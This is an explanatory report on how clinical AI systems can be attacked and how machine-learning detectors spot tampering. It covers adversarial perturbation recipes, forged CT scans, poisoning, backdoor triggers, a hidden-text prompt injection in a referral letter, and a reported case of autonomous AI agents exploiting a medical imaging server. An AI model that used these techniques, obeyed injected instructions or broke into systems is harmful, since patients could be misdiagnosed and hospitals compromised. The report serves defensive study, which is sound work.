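# Using machine-learning detectors to spot tampering and attacks on clinical AI systems

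## How could a clinical AI system be attacked, and what would a detector watch?

A clinical AI system consists of a machine-learning model used in patient care, the devices that supply its data, the archives that store the data, the software that moves it and the people who act on the model's output. Some models mark suspicious areas on scans. Others estimate which patients on a ward are about to get worse, recommend insulin doses or draft notes for a doctor to sign. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had more than 1,000 devices with machine learning on its register by 2024, according to Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *SAMD*.

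An attacker can change a diagnosis by altering a clinical AI system's data, model or output, while the hospital's screens still look normal. Conventional security software looks for malware and stolen passwords, but does not check whether the pixels of an X-ray are the ones the scanner recorded. Researchers have therefore proposed machine-learning detectors that monitor the clinical system for signs of an attack. Most evidence about these detectors comes from laboratory tests on public datasets, and they may perform quite differently in a working hospital.

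### One chest X-ray, from scanner to report

When a patient with sudden chest pain has an X-ray, the machine turns the radiation that passes through the chest into a grid of brightness values. A workstation beside the machine adds the patient's name, the date and the exposure settings, and saves everything in a DICOM file. DICOM is the standard format and network protocol for medical images. Malware on the workstation could change the image at this point, before any other copy exists to compare it with.

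The file then travels over the hospital network to the PACS, the archive that stores medical images and sends them out. If the hospital does not encrypt that link, an attacker on the network can alter the file on the way. An attacker inside the PACS has more time and can also alter the older X-rays that the radiologist uses for comparison. Getting in may be easy. TrendAI, a security vendor, claims that thousands of DICOM servers worldwide are on the open internet without basic protection, though that does not show how many of them feed an AI model.

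The PACS sends a copy to the computer that runs the model. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers set during training. The manufacturer trained it, probably on images from other hospitals, and shipped the weights as a file. An attacker therefore has three more targets: the training images, the model file, and the running copy of the model in the computer's memory.

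Two of these points have known weaknesses. OSV's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one in MONAI, an open-source toolkit for building medical imaging AI. One of MONAI's download functions unpacked model bundles without checking where the files would land, so a malicious bundle could have written files outside its own folder. The entry rates the flaw as medium in severity, and the developers have fixed it. The other weakness is in the running copy. Scripps News's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* covers a demonstration by the security firm Eclypsium, whose engineers changed a model's weights in memory in under a minute. The altered chatbot told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack needs a network route to one of the small processors that manage a server, and it works only where someone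 has switched off certain protections. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, responded that strong memory protection blocks the attack.

The model might return a 92% probability of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), with a coloured overlay on the image and a place near the top of the radiologist's list. This output also travels over a network, so an attacker who can change 92% to 8% in transit doesn't need to fool the model. Finally, the radiologist looks at the image and the model's output and writes the report, perhaps from a draft by a language model that was given the referral letter and earlier notes.

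The evidence available to a detector depends on where the attacker makes the change. If the attacker alters an image's pixels, the image itself contains traces of the attack. A detector that inspects only images will miss changes to the model's weights, because those changes leave the images untouched.

### Five kinds of attack, and the access each one needs

An **adversarial example** is an input changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a model gives the wrong answer. The attacker does not add noise at random. The usual recipe works out, pixel by pixel, which direction of change increases the model's error, takes a small step that way, and repeats:

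$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct answer, $L$ is the model's error, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how brightening each pixel would change the error. The operation $\Pi$ keeps each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, so that the change stays hard to see.

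In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) used this method on classifiers they had trained to find diabetic eye disease, pneumothorax and melanoma in public images. They fooled all three, with and without full access to the model. They expected money to be the motive, since a provider might alter an image so that an insurer's algorithm confirms a diagnosis for which the provider gets paid.

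More recent work has cut the effort an attacker needs. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed a single faint noise pattern using one model that analyses microscope images of tissue. They then added the same pattern to images bound for other models whose weights they had not used. On one public dataset, the accuracy of the KimiaNet model fell from 92.75% to 46.89%. An attacker who has such a pattern needs only a way to add it to images before they reach the model. The pattern disrupts the model's answers but doesn't let the attacker choose them, so it would be a poor way to hide one patient's tumour, though it would suit someone who wanted a laboratory's AI to fail.

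A **forged scan** is a medical image in which someone has added or removed realistic signs of disease. If an attacker erases a tumour from a patient's chest CT, the diagnostic model may work correctly and still miss the tumour, because the altered image doesn't show it. The radiologist sees the same image and so has no reason to question the result. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works, but must be able to overwrite the image, in the PACS or on the way to it, and have software that can generate realistic tissue.

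**Data poisoning** means corrupting the training data so that the model learns something false. *Veneno digital* ("Digital poison"), a newspaper article by Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues (2026) about their own review of 41 studies, reports that 100 to 500 manipulated images could be enough in a database of millions. It concludes that the effect depends on the number of manipulated images rather than their share of the database, because training goes through the same data repeatedly and each false example counts every time. Its example is a system for reading X-rays or allocating transplants that fails for one group of patients but stays accurate for everyone else, and so passes standard quality checks. The figures summarise other people's experiments, and the article names no hospital where this has happened. The attacker needs a way to contribute training images or labels, perhaps from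 a single participating hospital, but doesn't need access to the system in use.

A **backdoor** is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model might read chest X-rays correctly unless a small bright square appears in one corner, in which case it reports no pneumothorax regardless of what the lungs look like. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training images or altering the model file. The attacker also needs later access to the image to add the trigger, but can then choose which patients are affected.

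**Prompt injection** is text hidden in a document or message that a language model treats as an instruction. In the Help Net Security interview *If you can’t patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven explains that a PDF can carry hidden commands because language models take in both data and instructions as text. Older machine-learning systems kept the two apart. A referral letter could contain a line in white type telling the drafting assistant to leave out the pneumothorax. Of the five attacks, this one requires the least access, because patients and outside clinics send hospitals documents every day.

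According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), Korean researchers used injected text to get unsafe medical advice from three small commercial models in 94.4% of 216 conversations with virtual patients. The unsafe advice persisted in later turns in more than 80% of cases. The researchers then hid instructions in the user interface of larger models and tried to make them recommend a drug unsafe in pregnancy to a pregnant patient. This worked every time on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 80% of attempts on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. No real patients took part, and the rates apply only to the models and attack texts tested. An attack through the user interface also requires more access than one through a letter.

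### Which components could pass false data to the model

An X-ray takes a fairly orderly route to its model, but other devices depend on a looser collection of parts. An insulin-dosing program, for example, may use readings sent from one company's glucose meter through a patient's phone to a cloud server. The patient or clinic assembles that chain after the sale, so the model's maker cannot know every weak point in it.

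Hallajiyan and colleagues built a tool, SAMD, to list such weak points in advance, and tried it on five FDA-cleared devices on paper, without attacking any of them. SAMD first searches a device's public documents for the technologies it relies on, such as Wi-Fi, an operating system or an image viewer. For each technology, it fetches up to ten of the most recent entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A language model then keeps only the flaws that would let an attacker insert or alter data. With another prompt, SAMD writes out the steps of a possible attack for those that remain.

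| Device | What it does | One route for false data | Flaws SAMD kept | Flaws the researchers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | Wi-Fi link | 9 | 4 |
| ABMD | Measures bone density on CT scans | Ethernet link | 8 | 6 |
| IDx-DR v2.3 | Finds diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | DICOM viewer | 22 | 17 |
| KIDScore D3 | Scores embryos for transfer or freezing | People who operate the system | 1 | 1 |
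| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | Monitoring camera | 17 | 8 |

The search returned 165 flaws. SAMD kept 57, and the researchers manually confirmed that 36 of those could let false data through. Of the 36, 14 had no patch. The researchers also checked 22 of the 108 rejected flaws and found none that were relevant. In the attack SAMD described for IDx-DR, an intruder enters the clinic's network, perhaps by phishing, takes over the DICOM viewer through a known flaw, and changes the exposure of the retinal images. The model then gives the doctor the wrong disease grade.

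The counts do not rank the devices by safety, because manufacturers keep many technical details confidential. The single flaw listed under KIDScore D3 may reflect thin documentation more than sound design. Hallajiyan and colleagues report that the written attacks were 95.3% accurate on average, as marked by two other language models. That average gives each device equal weight. Counting each attack equally gives 32 out of 36, or 89%, and every failure was in the IDx-DR set. The list of attack routes is more reliable than these figures. In each of the five devices, false data could enter through a part other than the model.

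### Has anyone attacked a clinical AI model?

A confirmed attack here means that someone altered the inputs, training data, weights or output of a model in use on patients. Record theft does not count, nor does ransomware, even if it takes down the AI servers. One general news search, with follow-up searches on the one case that came close, found no such attack. The search did not cover incident databases or regulators' notices, so the result is weak evidence that no attack has happened. A successful attack would also be hard to recognise, because a missed pneumothorax looks much the same whether an attacker caused it or the model erred.

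The case that came close dates from September 2026. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes how an operator gave autonomous AI agents a list of university addresses in East Asia and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning command-line control of a machine. The account relies on Amazon's threat researchers, who found the operator's own server open on the internet and announced the case on the AWS security blog. The agents spent about 16 hours on a database without success, then more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of names and passwords. They got in through a medical imaging application. About 11 minutes after starting to map its functions, they had found an unknown flaw in its file upload that let them write files anywhere on the server. In a later session they planted a program, ran it by calling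 the application's own training function, and took full control.

IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* names the application as MONAI Label and adds that Amazon has only moderate confidence in the attacker's link to China. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* describes MONAI Label as an annotation tool, meaning that people use it to mark up images, which can then be used to train a model. It is therefore outside patient care, and none of these accounts mentions an altered scan, label or model. But whoever controls an annotation server has the access needed to poison training data. According to Mynavi News's *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026), the developers published a warning on 18 November and a fixed version four days later, and told anyone who had run an older version on an untrusted network to look for altered files before restarting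 it.

In this case, the signs were in the network traffic and the login records, so a program that inspects images would have missed them.

### How an anomaly detector works

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what normal data or behaviour looks like and flags cases that depart from it. To build one, engineers collect cases they believe to be harmless. If the collection already contains an attack, the program learns that attack as part of normal. The program summarises the collected cases and scores each new case by its distance from the summary. Someone then picks a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

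With a single measurement the arithmetic is short. Say the detector measures the fine-grained noise in chest X-rays from one machine, and last year's images averaged 10 units with a standard deviation of 2. The score of a new image with noise $x$ is

$$s = \frac{|x - 10|}{2}$$

An image with a noise level of 12 scores 1, while one with a level of 17 scores 3.5 and raises an alarm if the threshold is 3. Practical detectors combine many measurements, or score an image by how poorly a neural network trained on normal images reproduces it. Some developers also train detectors on examples of known attacks, which helps catch those attacks but is less likely to help with new ones.

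The same procedure can monitor any step on the X-ray's route: the pixels as they reach the model, the training images and their labels, the traffic between machines, and the text that goes into and out of a drafting assistant. It can also monitor the model's answers over weeks for drift, a change over time in inputs, outputs or accuracy, whatever the cause. A simpler check works for the model file. Comparing its digital fingerprint with the manufacturer's shows whether anyone has changed the file since it shipped, but not whether someone has changed the running copy in memory.

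Three numbers describe how well a detector does, and eight invented X-rays are enough to show them. The threshold is 6.

| X-ray | What happened | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attack: adversarial noise | 9 | Yes |
| B | No attack: failing X-ray panel | 8 | Yes |
| C | Attack: tumour erased | 7 | Yes |
| D | No attack: new scanner software | 5 | No |
| E | Attack: tumour added | 4 | No |
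| F | No attack: ordinary image | 3 | No |
| G | No attack: ordinary image | 2 | No |
| H | No attack: ordinary image | 1 | No |

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm. The detector caught A and C but missed E, so its detection rate is 2 out of 3, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, which here is 1 out of 5, or 20%. X-ray B counts as harmless only because nobody attacked it. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would catch all three attacks but double the false-alarm rate to 40%, because D would also raise an alarm.

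AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked case above a random harmless one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. It doesn't require a fixed threshold. The three attacked and five harmless images in the table form 15 pairs. Attacked image A outscores all five harmless images, C outscores four and E outscores three, so the detector ranks 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, an AUC of 80%. A detector with a high AUC can still produce useless alarms, because AUC does not depend on the base rate, the share of all cases that are really attacked. When attacks are rare, the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, can be very low.

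X-rays B and D also show that an alarm doesn't identify its cause. The score measures only how far a reading is from normal. An unusual reading can come from an attack, or from a fault, such as a failing panel or a wrong setting, that may hurt patients though nobody intended it. It can also come from a harmless change, such as a software update that makes the images look different but no worse. Preuveneers makes the same point about detectors on hospital networks. He recommends learning a separate baseline for each type of device, or even each device, since old medical equipment behaves oddly but in the same way every day. He also says a person should review whatever the detector flags, and the detector should learn from the decision. However, a reviewer who mistakes an attack for something harmless teaches the detector to ignore the next one. Records from outside the detector help the reviewer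 most. If the maintenance calendar lists a firmware update for 3 a.m., the update is a likely explanation for a burst of strange traffic at that hour.

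## How do detectors recognise images altered to fool a diagnostic model?

Most detectors measure how the diagnostic model responds to an image, because comparing the image's pixels with those of earlier images may not reveal tampering. Images of two healthy patients differ from each other far more than an altered image differs from its original. Some detectors check whether the model's internal values are typical for the diagnosis it gave. Others add random noise to the image and measure how much the diagnosis changes. Researchers have tested both approaches almost entirely on public image collections, using attacks they ran themselves.

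### Looking for unusual features inside the model

A diagnostic neural network processes an image in layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger shapes, and the last layer turns the result into a probability of disease. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called features. If the second-to-last layer has 128 units, it turns every X-ray into 128 numbers, which define a point in a 128-dimensional space. X-rays of healthy lungs tend to cluster in one part of that space and X-rays with a pneumothorax in another. An attack moves an X-ray's point far enough to change the diagnosis, but often leaves it where ordinary X-rays rarely fall.

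**Kernel density** measures how crowded that place is. The detector takes the class $k$ that the model has assigned to a new image $x$, collects the training images $X_k$ of the same class, and calculates

$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the image's list of features, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how close a training image must be to contribute much. A training image in the same place contributes 1, and a distant one contributes almost nothing. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and there are only two training images. If they lie at distances of 0.5 and 1 from the new image, they contribute 0.78 and 0.37, which average to a density of 0.57. If they lie at distances of 3 and 3.5, the density is about 0.00006, which suggests that the new image doesn't belong with them.

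**Local intrinsic dimensionality**, or LID, depends on how the distances to the nearest neighbours compare with one another. With $r_i(x)$ as the distance from the new image to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, and $n$ neighbours in all, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{r_i(x)}{r_n(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

If three neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, dividing each distance by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The natural logarithms of these ratios are −1.39, −0.69 and 0, which average −0.69, so the LID is 1 divided by 0.69, or about 1.4. If the neighbours lie at 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0 instead, the ratios are 0.9, 0.95 and 1, their logarithms average −0.052, and the LID is about 19.

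The result is a dimension because it measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows as the search widens. Doubling the search radius gives twice as many neighbours along a line, four times as many on a flat sheet, and about half a million times as many in 19 dimensions. In 19 dimensions, nearly all the neighbours therefore lie close to the outer edge, at similar distances. Ordinary images fill only a thin region of the feature space, since anatomy limits how they can vary. An attack can push an image out of that region to a point where its nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. In practice, engineers use more than three neighbours and calculate a separate LID for each layer.

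*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) applies the same idea to the model's gradients, which describe how its error changes as its weights change. The paper reports detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs.

The Mahalanobis distance is another common measure. It extends the score for a single measurement, distance from the average divided by the standard deviation, to many features at once:

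$$M(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is again the list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average list for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary and which rise and fall together. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class. According to *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which includes this detector for comparison, the reasoning is that attacks typically push an image away from the region that natural data occupy.

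Engineers often turn such scores into alarms by training a small classifier on clean images and on images they have attacked themselves. *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (2020) describes a detector that needs no attacked images. It models the features of clean medical images as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and rejects any image whose features fall where those of clean images are rare.

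### The 2019 tests on eye, chest and skin images

The first results for medical images were very good. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) trained three models based on ResNet-50, a common image network, to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. They then attacked all three with four methods, using full access to the models' weights. Three of the methods are versions of the pixel-by-pixel recipe described earlier. FGSM (fast gradient sign method) takes a single step, BIM (basic iterative method) takes many smaller ones, and PGD (projected gradient descent) takes many from a random starting point. The fourth, CW (Carlini and Wagner), searches for a change that raises a wrong answer's score above the right answer's.

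The BIM, PGD and CW attacks cut the diagnostic models' accuracy to below 1% while changing no pixel by more than one brightness step out of 255. Attacks on everyday photographs often need changes of more than eight steps.

Ma and colleagues trained four kinds of detector on some of the attacked images and tested them on others. One used kernel density and another used LID. The other two learned directly from the second-last layer's features, one using the full values and the other using rounded values. The table gives their AUCs for FGSM and PGD, in per cent.

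| Detector | Eye, FGSM | Eye, PGD | Chest, FGSM | Chest, PGD | Skin, FGSM | Skin, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LID | 94.2 | 99.5 | 78.4 | 95.2 | 64.8 | 92.7 |
| Full features | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| Rounded features | 98.9 | 99.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 86.5 | 95.5 |

The full-feature detector stayed above 98% for every attack and dataset, including BIM and CW. The worst result, 64.8%, was for LID against FGSM on skin photographs. FGSM was also the least effective attack on those photographs, leaving the model with 30% accuracy, compared with less than 1% for the other three. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* found a related pattern in cancer imaging, where detectors caught large alterations more accurately than small ones. An attacker may therefore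 face a trade-off, since a smaller change is less likely to be detected but also less likely to fool the model.

On everyday photographs, the same kinds of detector often had AUCs below 80% against some of these attacks. To find out why medical images were different, Ma and colleagues mapped the parts of each image that most influenced the model. In a photograph of a cat, an attack shifted the most influential area from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, attacks shifted it from the diseased area to places irrelevant to the diagnosis. The models' internal response to a medical image was also simpler and often covered only a small area, so even a slight distortion was easy to detect. Ma and colleagues warned that an attacker who concentrated on the diseased area might produce features that a detector couldn't distinguish from normal ones.

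A clinical product may not get the same results. The chest X-ray model was 94% accurate on clean images, but its AUC was only 61%, so it was not much better than chance at ranking diseased lungs above healthy ones. A model that has learned more about the disease might have richer features, in which an attack is harder to spot. The skin experiment also set aside only 107 images for testing the detectors.

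Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on the other three, and reported AUCs of 100% throughout. However, the training and test sets contained attacked versions of the same patients' images, so the detectors weren't tested on new patients. In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed later tested kernel density on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The method classified 83% to 84% of images correctly when the attack was the one it had trained on, but only 66% to 72% when the attack was different. These figures don't directly contradict the 2019 AUCs, because accuracy and AUC measure different things. The drop on unfamiliar attacks is still a problem for a hospital, which can't know what method an attacker will use.

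### Adding noise to see whether the answer moves

A detector can also work from the model's answers alone. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a test that needs no second model and no view of the internal features:

1. Run the diagnostic model on the image and record the probability of disease.
2. Add a little random noise to every pixel, run the model again, and record how far the probability moves.
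3. Repeat the second step until there are eight results, and take the median.
4. Raise an alarm if the median movement exceeds the threshold.

The noise on each pixel comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$. For most of their results, $\varepsilon$ was 0.03, or 3% of the brightness range. The threshold was

$$\theta = 2 \cdot \mathrm{std}(t)$$

where $t$ is the set of movements measured on clean images. Suppose those movements have a standard deviation of 0.05, so that the threshold is 0.10. A clean X-ray might go from a 96% probability of pneumonia to 94%, a movement of 0.02, and raise no alarm. An attacked X-ray of the same lungs might start at 8% and jump to 85% after the noise. That movement of 0.77 raises an alarm, and its direction also suggests what the original diagnosis was.

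Random noise has little effect on a clean image because the contributions of individual pixels mostly cancel out. If each of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a 224-by-224 image can shift the model's score by the same small amount $a$ per unit of brightness, an attack that changes every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the score by about $50{,}000 \times 0.01a = 500a$. Random noise raises the score through some pixels and lowers it through others, so its typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. At a strength of 0.03, noise typically shifts the score by $\sqrt{50{,}000} \times 0.03a$, or about $7a$.

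According to Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, adding noise undoes an attack because it swamps the attacker's faint pattern but leaves the picture mostly intact. They checked this with a similarity score on which 1 means identical. A chest X-ray scored 0.837 against its noisy copy, while the attack pattern on its own scored only 0.137 against its noisy copy. The point at which the attacks stop may also matter. DeepFool, one of the attacks they used, looks for the smallest change that flips the model's diagnosis and then stops, and they seem to have stopped the other multi-step attacks once the diagnosis changed. This leaves the image only just over the border between two diagnoses, so a small further change can restore the original one.

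They tested three networks (ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and ViT-B16) on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with four attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool. Each table cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate, averaged over the four attacks.

| Network | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
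| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

The mean detection rate was 94.8% and the mean false-alarm rate was 3.0%, though even 3% can mean that most alarms are false when attacks are rare. The paper's headline figure of 99.8%, labelled accuracy in the abstract, is actually a detection rate. It is the best of 36 results, for DeepFool against ResNet50V2 on brain scans. The lowest was 81.7%, for FGSM against the same network on retinal photographs.

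The averages leave out two groups of images: those the model had misread before any attack, and those on which the attack failed. For ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also ran the test on all 624 images, with a threshold they set by hand. The detection rate fell to 86.1%, mostly because of images the model had misread from the start. The test detected 93.8% of the 557 images the model had originally read correctly, including those on which the attack failed, but only about 15 of the other 67. Missing images in this second group does less harm, because an attacker who wants a wrong answer on one of them doesn't need to change anything. Missing a failed attack matters more, because the attacker may try again.

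The researchers tried five noise levels, from 0.01 to 0.05, and chose 0.03 after seeing how each performed on the test images, which is another reason to expect lower rates elsewhere. The best level depended on the network and the type of image, and for the DeepFool attack it was only 0.01. A hospital would have to choose a level before knowing which attack to expect. The paper also claims that nobody can craft an attack adapted to the noise test, but its experiments don't include an attacker who knows about the test. It reports, without giving figures, that the Mahalanobis detector was less accurate and raised more false alarms on every network.

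The noise test is more practical for hospitals that buy sealed products, because they need only permission to run the model several more times on each image. A detector based on internal features requires access to the model's internals, which the manufacturer may not provide.

A large movement doesn't always mean an attack, though. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a similar test on deepfakes. The test relied on shifts in the probabilities from several deepfake classifiers, and it failed because ordinary JPEG compression caused shifts that looked just like those from an attack. The same may not happen with X-rays, but a hospital that compresses its images would need to check.

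A detector that combines noise with other small changes can still be misled. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (2022) measured how adding noise to an image, or shifting, flipping or rotating it, changed a model's answers. A second program, AdvJudge, used these measurements together to decide whether the image was an attack. In the handful of errors the paper examines, the noise measurement wrongly suggested that the missed attacks were harmless. The one false alarmCame mainly from the flip, shift and rotation measurements.

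### Checking explanations and reconstructions

Both approaches above were designed for images, but many clinical models use health records. Watson and Al Moubayed built detectors for both kinds of data using SHAP, a method that calculates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from only age and blood lactate, and gives the average patient a 20% risk and one patient a 60% risk. Knowing this patient's age alone would raise the estimate from 20% to 25%, and knowing the lactate alone would raise it to 50%. Lactate therefore adds 30 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes after age. SHAP assigns lactate the average, 32.5 points, and age the remaining 7.5. An attack that makes small changes to the record can noticeably change how the points are divided, because the false prediction depends on inputs that normally matter little.

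Watson and Al Moubayed attacked a model that predicts death from intensive-care records, cutting its accuracy from 81% to 43%. They then trained a small neural network on SHAP values from genuine and attacked records, and it correctly classified 77% of records as genuine or attacked. They also attacked a model that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and their detector for those attacks was 88% accurate.

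These two figures come from different detectors. The 88% came from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and rebuild it. It learned only from the SHAP values of genuine X-rays, so it should rebuild those values well and the values from attacked images badly. With the same approach, Watson and Al Moubayed reached an accuracy of only 66% on the intensive-care records and 53% on a second collection of health records.

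The autoencoder handled unfamiliar attacks on X-rays better than networks trained directly on attacked images. Those networks were 99% to 100% accurate against the attack they had trained on, but only 46% to 65% accurate against another. The autoencoder's accuracy stayed at 86% to 88% when the attack changed. It still needed some attack examples, which a small classifier used to learn how large a rebuilding error should count as suspicious. The detectors' errors also disproportionately affected patients with an enlarged heart, whose X-rays made up 29% of the images but 40% of those misclassified.

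Engineers can also apply an autoencoder to the image itself and use it as a filter in front of the diagnostic model. The score is the average squared difference between the image's $n$ pixels $x_j$ and the rebuilt pixels $\hat{x}_j$:

$$L(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

If an autoencoder rebuilds three pixels with values 10, 20 and 30 as 10, 21 and 28, the mean squared error is $(0 + 1 + 4)/3$, or about 1.7. If an attacker changes the last pixel to 90 and the autoencoder still rebuilds it as 28, the error rises to about 1,282. This kind of filter works well against attacks that change one pixel a lot, but a faint change spread over the whole image adds much less to the error.

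The method also assumes that an autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar data badly, which is not always true. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild data far from anything in its training set. Such data get a score of zero and raise no alarm, and an attacker could aim to produce them.

### New scanners and unfamiliar attacks

A hospital's images change whenever it buys or adjusts a scanner, so a detector has to cope with those changes as well as with attacks. Recent tests across scanners are scarce, and the most relevant one, *AdverX-Ray* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025), involved no attacks. Its detector is a network trained to recognise X-rays from one model of machine. During training, a second network produced imitation X-ray patches, and the first learned to tell them from real ones. In use, the first network scores 64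 small patches chosen at random from each X-ray and averages the scores.

Caetano and colleagues built five such detectors, each for a different X-ray machine model, using chest X-rays from a Spanish collection that covers 29 models. Each detector had to distinguish its own machine's images from those of the others. The average AUC was 96.2%, compared with 56.0% for a plain variational autoencoder, though the plain autoencoder did better on the GE machine. At a threshold that caught 95% of images from other machines, the detectors also wrongly flagged 19.7% of images from their own machines.

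A new scanner might therefore set off an attack detector, but neither Ma and colleagues nor Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested this.

The choice of threshold can reduce false alarms caused by harmless changes in images. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector that tests batches of images instead of single ones. The test used attacked photographs from CIFAR-10 and, as a harmless change, clean photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of the same kinds of objects. The detector's scores separated the two almost perfectly, but a threshold that assumed clean images never change could still flag the harmless batches as attacks. *USAD* suggests using the harmless batches to set the threshold, so that only 1%, 3% or 5% of them raise an alarm. A hospital could similarly set its threshold using images that include some from all its scanners, before and after software updates.

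Detectors have also made progress on unfamiliar attacks outside conventional diagnostic models. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a detector for models that take in both images and text. The detector was trained only on PGD attacks but still ranked images well on four other attacks, including CW. The evaluation, unlike that of the noise study, also included attackers who knew about the detector.

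Most of this work concerns models that choose between diagnoses. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) found little research on detecting attacks against segmentation models, which outline an organ or a tumour on a scan. Doctors use these outlines to plan radiotherapy, so an altered one could direct radiation at the wrong tissue.

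## Can software tell when disease has been forged into a scan or erased from it?

The detectors in the previous section rely on the diagnostic model behaving unusually when it processes an altered image. A forged scan may not trigger this, because the model can correctly interpret what the fake image shows. A convincing fake tumour should produce much the same internal features in the model as a real one, and a little added noise shouldn't change the model's answer. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review article, makes the same distinction between a model that misreads a genuine image and an image that is itself synthetic. To catch a forgery, a detector has to look for signs that some of the pixels didn't come from the scanner.

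### The 2019 test on lung scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that software could automatically add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it from them. The program replaces a small block of the scan with tissue made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other, as in AdverX-Ray. In a penetration test at a working hospital, the researchers also hid a device on the link from a CT scanner and used it to intercept and alter scans.

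Three radiologists then diagnosed 80 lung scans without being told that some were forged. Thirty had cancer added, 30 had cancer removed, and the other 20 were genuine, of which 10 had cancer. A screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 read the same scans. The table shows how many forged scans got the diagnosis the forger wanted.

| Reader | Cancer added (30 scans) | Cancer removed (30 scans) |
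|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 | 28 |
| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 30 | 27 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 30 | 26 |
| Screening model | 30 | 26 |

The forgeries misled the radiologists in 89 of 90 readings of added cancer and 81 of 90 readings of removed cancer. The paper's text gives higher rates for removal, 94% in one place and 95.8% in another, possibly because some figures are per nodule rather than per patient. The text also says the model was wrong every time, but the paper's table shows it was wrong 56 times out of 60. The radiologists did well on the genuine scans, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. They thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist noticed anything strange, which was some noise where the program had removed a nodule.

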